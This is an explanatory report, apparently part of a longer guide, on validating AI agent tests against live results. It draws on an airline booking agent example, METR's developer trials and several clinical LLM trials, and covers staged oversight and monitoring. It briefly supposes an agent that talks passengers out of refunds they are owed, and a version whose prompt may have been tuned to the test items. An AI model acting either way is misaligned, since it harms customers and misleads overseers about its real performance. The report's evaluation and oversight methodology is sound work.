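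Business value is also an unreliable guide when the company and its customers want different things. For example, an agent that talks passengers out of refunds they are owed saves the airline money. The airline should also choose some tasks based on how much harm a failure would do, such as those about unaccompanied children.

Experts know the rules, but they may assume that everyone will solve a task their way. *Benchmarks as Software* describes tests that broke when agents found valid solutions the designers hadn't expected. Experts may also phrase requests more clearly than a hurried passenger would. The airline can take the wording of requests from real messages and have its staff decide the correct outcomes.

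The call for diagnostic results is the easiest to defend. In the graphene test, PyTorchKR reports that one model failed 13 times, but in 11 of those runs it left no results file, and it got the fit wrong in only two. A developer who saw only the score might have tried to improve the model's physics. However, breaking results down makes each figure less precise. If the airline divides 280 requests equally among 14 kinds, each kind has 20, and a success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Those figures can show a developer where to look, but the airline should base its launch decision on the limits it set before the test.

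## Checking the test against real use

Even a carefully built test can only predict how the airline's agent will perform with passengers. To check the prediction, the tester runs the same test on several versions of the agent, releases those versions in stages and compares each version's score with its results in real use.

### Comparing scores with live results

Suppose the airline tests five versions on the same 280 tasks and then puts each into service for a month, with staff approving every change. Employees grade a random 1,000 live requests per version by the same rules as in the test. They grade what the agent proposed, before any correction by staff:

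| Version | Test score | Correct in service | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 87% | 3 |
| B | 92% | 90% | 2 |
| C | 94% | 91% | 3 |
| D | 96% | 93% | 3 |
| E | 97% | 88% | 9 |

For versions A to D, the test score is two or three points too high but ranks the versions correctly, so the airline can subtract three points and keep using the test. Version E has the best test score and the second-worst live result. Its developers may have tuned the prompt on the test tasks, or that month's requests may have been harder. The tester can check by running version D on the same month's requests. If D still gets 93% right, harder requests were not the cause of E's poor live result.

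Five versions are a small sample. If test scores and live results were unrelated, the two rankings would still be identical 1 time in 120 with five versions, and 1 time in 6 with three. The airline also won't release versions that do badly in the test, so it has live results only for versions with similar scores, whose order can easily change by chance.

### How teams check deployed agents now

Most teams have no test score to put in such a table. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. Fifteen of them had no set of tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. The other five had built their own test sets.

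The interviews suggest why public benchmarks rarely fit. Regulated industries have little public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. One team gives each client different tools and localised dialogue, so no standard test covers all its agents. Results can also come late. For example, a team whose agent helps obtain insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed.

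The paper's summary says that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, but only 86 of the 306 survey responses concerned agents in production or pilot use, and only 31 of those included an answer to the question about evaluation methods. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% chose model judges and 42% chose rules. The 74% therefore includes everyone who used human checking, whether or not it was their main method. With so few answers, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, and many respondents probably came from the researchers' own networks.

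Human checking also includes staff who approve an agent's actions in production. These staff protect users, but their approvals help measure the agent's performance only if someone records how often they correct it.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system works on real cases but nobody acts on its output. *AI is already in the theatre of war* describes a silent trial of PEACH, a hospital chatbot for care around surgery. In 240 real-world uses, clinicians made their decisions first, then compared the chatbot's output with guidelines and expert consensus.

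The airline can copy each passenger's messages to the agent, which works in a copy of the booking system while staff serve the passenger. The trial estimates how often the agent would be right on the current mix of requests, including kinds that nobody thought to put in the test. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that such silent use can also show how a system performs for different groups and how many alerts it would generate. The airline's equivalent of alerts is the cases the agent would hand to staff. The trial can also include versions of the agent that the airline would never release, which gives a wider range of trial scores to compare with test scores.

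A silent trial can't test a whole conversation with the agent, because the passenger only answers the employee. If the agent would have asked about bags but the employee asked about dates, nobody knows how the passenger would have answered the agent. The tester can still grade the agent's next step at each point in the employee's conversation. Staff also make mistakes, so when their booking differs from the agent's, someone who doesn't know who made which should judge between them.

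Keeping the output hidden can be hard to justify. *Transforming sepsis management* discusses this problem in sepsis prediction, where a silent system may produce a warning that could help a patient. Similarly, the airline's agent might detect that an employee has put an 11-year-old on a forbidden connection. The airline should decide in advance which warnings to pass on, and record each one.

The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that silent trials vary in method and have no agreed standard. The airline should therefore set the trial's length and pass mark before the trial starts. Even a perfect result would not show that the agent makes passengers better off, because no passengers will have used it.

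### Randomized trials

To measure the agent's effect, the airline needs a comparison group, which it can get by assigning passengers at random to the agent or to staff. The two groups then differ only by chance at the start, so a difference in results too large to be explained by chance is evidence of the agent's effect.

A test needs far more passengers to detect a difference in rare results than in common ones. If staff get 95% of bookings right and the agent gets 97%, about 1,500 passengers in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise in serious errors from 1 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 passengers in each group, or more than three weeks of the airline's requests.

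The groups can also affect each other. During a storm, a fast agent may book the last seats for its passengers before staff can offer them to theirs. The agent would then look better than staff even if passengers as a whole gained nothing. Assigning whole flights, rather than individual passengers, to the agent or to staff reduces the problem when passengers mostly compete for seats with others from the same flight, but the airline then needs many flights for the test.

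### METR's trial with software developers

Users' opinions are a poor substitute for a trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks first, they could not appear more productive by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. They earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review.

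The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they used AI, it was mainly the Cursor Pro code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in the study period of February to June 2025. The measure was

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The tasks done with AI happened to be somewhat harder, and the 19% adjusts for this. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34%.

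Before starting, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects well. The projects were large, and the AI lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers warn against applying the result to newer models, smaller projects or people working on unfamiliar code.

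### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
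| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new estimates unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI. A cut in pay to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Some participants ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

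Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and doesn't affect the others. If the developer submits only the unaffected tasks, the trial finds no effect. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) calculates, rather than measures, a 20% speedup by deliberately assuming large benefits for the missing tasks and developers. The calculation shows how much the missing data could matter.

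METR is now changing its design. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or give developers fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and detecting the same effect would take more people. METR also plans to use records of AI use, questionnaires and tests of agents working alone.

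The airline will have similar trouble with passengers who leave the chat to call staff. Suppose it assigns 1,000 passengers to the agent and 200 of them leave. The agent gets 776 of the other 800 bookings right, or 97%. If the 200 who left had the hardest requests, comparing that 97% with the staff's results on a full group of 1,000 favours the agent. The tester should count every passenger in the group the airline first assigned them to, whoever served them.

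### The public using models for medical decisions

An Oxford-led randomized trial (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether language models help members of the public with medical decisions. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all released in 2024. Participants had to identify the condition in a written scenario and decide what to do, such as treating it at home or going to hospital.

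*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that models working alone identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while the 1,298 participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The models alone chose the right course of action 56% of the time, compared with 44% for participants using them. On both measures, these participants did no better than people without a model.

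Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to find where the success was lost:

| Condition | Correct condition identified |
|---|---|
| Model alone, full description written by physicians | 95% |
| Model given a single message written by a patient | 83% |
| Model in a conversation of several messages | 64% |
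| Person using the model | 34% |

The first two steps account for 31 points of the loss, and a tester could measure that part by using patients' own wording and longer conversations. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the model's answers, so measuring them requires human participants. This split comes from one trial and may be different elsewhere.

The airline's agent makes the booking itself, so passengers have less chance to misuse its answer. They still have to choose between flights and notice mistakes in the summary. A test that grades only the agent's messages would not show whether they can do either.

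Tests of newer models don't settle whether the gap has closed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on judging medical urgency. It found that test format affected how often models appeared to fail, but it used scripted messages, not real users.

### Better notes without clearly better outcomes

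*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of a model in ordinary medical care, run at 16 clinics in Kenya between April and July 2025. The model, a 2025 version of GPT-4o, read clinicians' notes as they typed and warned of possible problems in green, yellow or red. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians rather than patients, because clinicians may apply what they learned from the model's advice on one patient to the next.

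The main analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 patients enrolled. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a clear effect in either direction.

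Reviewers of 2,000 consultations rated diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had access to the model. These ratings alone would have suggested a benefit to patients that the trial could not confirm.

One obstacle was that clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of these cases, and the experts judged 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it to be unjustified.

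The trial could have missed a modest benefit because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They report that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as hospital admissions and deaths, could take more than 100,000 patients.

### Do benchmarks show readiness for clinical use?

*Position* (Zhang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that developers should use benchmarks to find promising medical models but not to justify deploying them. It cites models that scored well but failed in practice, and others with modest scores that helped patients. To justify deployment, it calls for more prospective studies, which collect results as the system is used.

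*Position* makes a stronger claim in one version of its abstract, that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish" readiness, than in the version on the conference's website, which says they "often tell us very little" about it. The trials support the weaker claim. They show that particular benchmarks missed how people used the models, but they don't prove that no benchmark could predict a clinical result. Raman and colleagues argue more narrowly that some assumptions, such as that patients will follow advice, can only be tested with people.

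The usual reply is that trials are slow and expensive, and that the model may be out of date by the time they end. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about systems that calculate medical risks, noting that a trial typically takes at least a year, during which both the system and medical practice can change.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the delay between a model's release and the publication of research on it. Of 11,628 publications on language models in medicine, only 84 were randomized trials. Trials that named a model appeared a median of 21 months after its release, compared with three months for preprints. In 62% of these trials, the model belonged to a family its developer had stopped updating. Half of the trials did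 not identify the exact version, so nobody can tell which system their results describe.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the length of trials. Among studies of model families still under development, randomized trials were no further behind than other studies. But that group included only 22 trials, and a long trial can begin with a current model and end after the developer has dropped that model. So the comparison can't fully separate the effect of a poor choice of model from that of a slow trial.

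Trials can adapt to new models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest making the model a replaceable part of the trial. Fosset and colleagues recommend drawing on platform trials, which can add and drop treatments under one continuing plan. To limit the cost, Raman and colleagues propose testing patients' wording and conversations first, and running trials only to test the most important remaining assumptions.

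The objection is weaker for the airline, which can enrol 3,000 passengers in two days and check most bookings the same week. A trial is worth running if its results arrive before the airline replaces the agent, and that is much easier to achieve with bookings than with a disease that develops over years.

### Loosening oversight in stages

Releasing a system in stages limits the harm from mistakes that earlier tests missed. For agents in pathology laboratories, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends silent use first, then a pilot with human approval, limited permissions and a tested fallback, and only then full use.

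After a silent trial, the airline could loosen its checks as the number of live changes grows:

| Changes | What staff do |
|---|---|
| First 3,000 | Approve every change before it takes effect |
| Next 12,000 | Review every change afterwards, on the same day |
| All later changes | Check a random sample each week |

If staff find no serious error in the first 3,000 changes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. After 15,000 changes without one, it could be as high as about 1 in 5,000. From the 3,001st change, a mistake can reach a passenger before an employee sees it, so the airline should restrict what the agent can do, for example by capping the size of refunds.

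Each step should depend on results as well as the number of changes. The airline should also choose the first passengers at random. If it starts with volunteers or simple requests, a good result may not carry over to everyone else. With random selection, the passengers still served by staff form a comparison group, so the release is also a randomized trial.

During the approval stage, the airline needs to know whether staff check the agent's work. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians received advice from a model without being warned that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The advice improved their accuracy, but they also relied on it when it was bad.

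The airline can place 50 deliberately wrong changes among those awaiting approval and block them from reaching the real database. If staff stop 35 of them, they catch 70% of errors. If they also correct 70 of the agent's own 2,000 changes, the agent probably made about 100 mistakes, including about 30 that staff missed.

### Monitoring after launch

Once staff no longer approve every change, the airline can grade a random sample each week. The sample has to be large enough to reveal a problem. Suppose the agent normally gets 3% of bookings wrong, and a change in the fare rules doubles that to 6%. If the airline grades 100 bookings a week and sets an alarm at seven errors, it has about a 40% chance of noticing in the first week. If it grades 400 and sets the alarm at 19 errors, the chance is nearly 90%. Either setting would cause a false alarm in about 3% of normal weeks.

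Monitoring can show that results have changed, but not why. Complaints may fall after launch because the holiday season has ended. Fosset and colleagues therefore distinguish between monitoring a system's technical performance, monitoring patients' results and running studies that can establish cause. A system can remain accurate but stop helping patients, for example because staff no longer act on its warnings. If the cause matters for a decision, the airline can have staff continue to handle a small random group of passengers after launch, for comparison.

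If the airline introduces a new model and a new prompt in the same week, it is also hard to tell which one caused any improvement. The airline can instead randomly assign each passenger to one of the four combinations of old or new model and old or new prompt. Every passenger then contributes to both the comparison of models and the comparison of prompts, and the tester can see whether the new prompt helps only with the new model.

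### Late results, privacy and harm

Some results arrive too late for a quick decision. Agweyu and colleagues followed patients for 14 days and acknowledge that this may have been too short. Early signs can help, but the tester must check that they predict the final result. Raman and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which health workers liked notes written with a model's help, but the model did not help them direct medical tests to the patients who needed them. The airline might count passengers who contact it again within two days, then check whether they are also the ones who have problems at the airport.

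Removing personal details to protect privacy can also remove information that the test needs. In the Kenyan trial, the system stripped out names and contact details before passing the notes to the model. If the airline removes dates of birth from its recordings, it can no longer test whether the agent recognises an unaccompanied child. It can instead replace each date with a false one that keeps the passenger's age on the day of travel. A live trial needs real data, so the airline must restrict access and tell passengers how it will use their data.

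A trial can also harm the people in it. In Kenya, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. The airline similarly needs to decide before launch when to pause the agent, such as after two forbidden refunds in the first 500 requests. If the true rate of forbidden refunds is 1 in 1,000, the airline's limit, this rule has a 9% chance of pausing the agent unnecessarily. If the rate is 1 in 100, the chance of a pause is 96%. If even one child is stranded overnight, the airline should stop the agent from handling unaccompanied children until it knows what went wrong.
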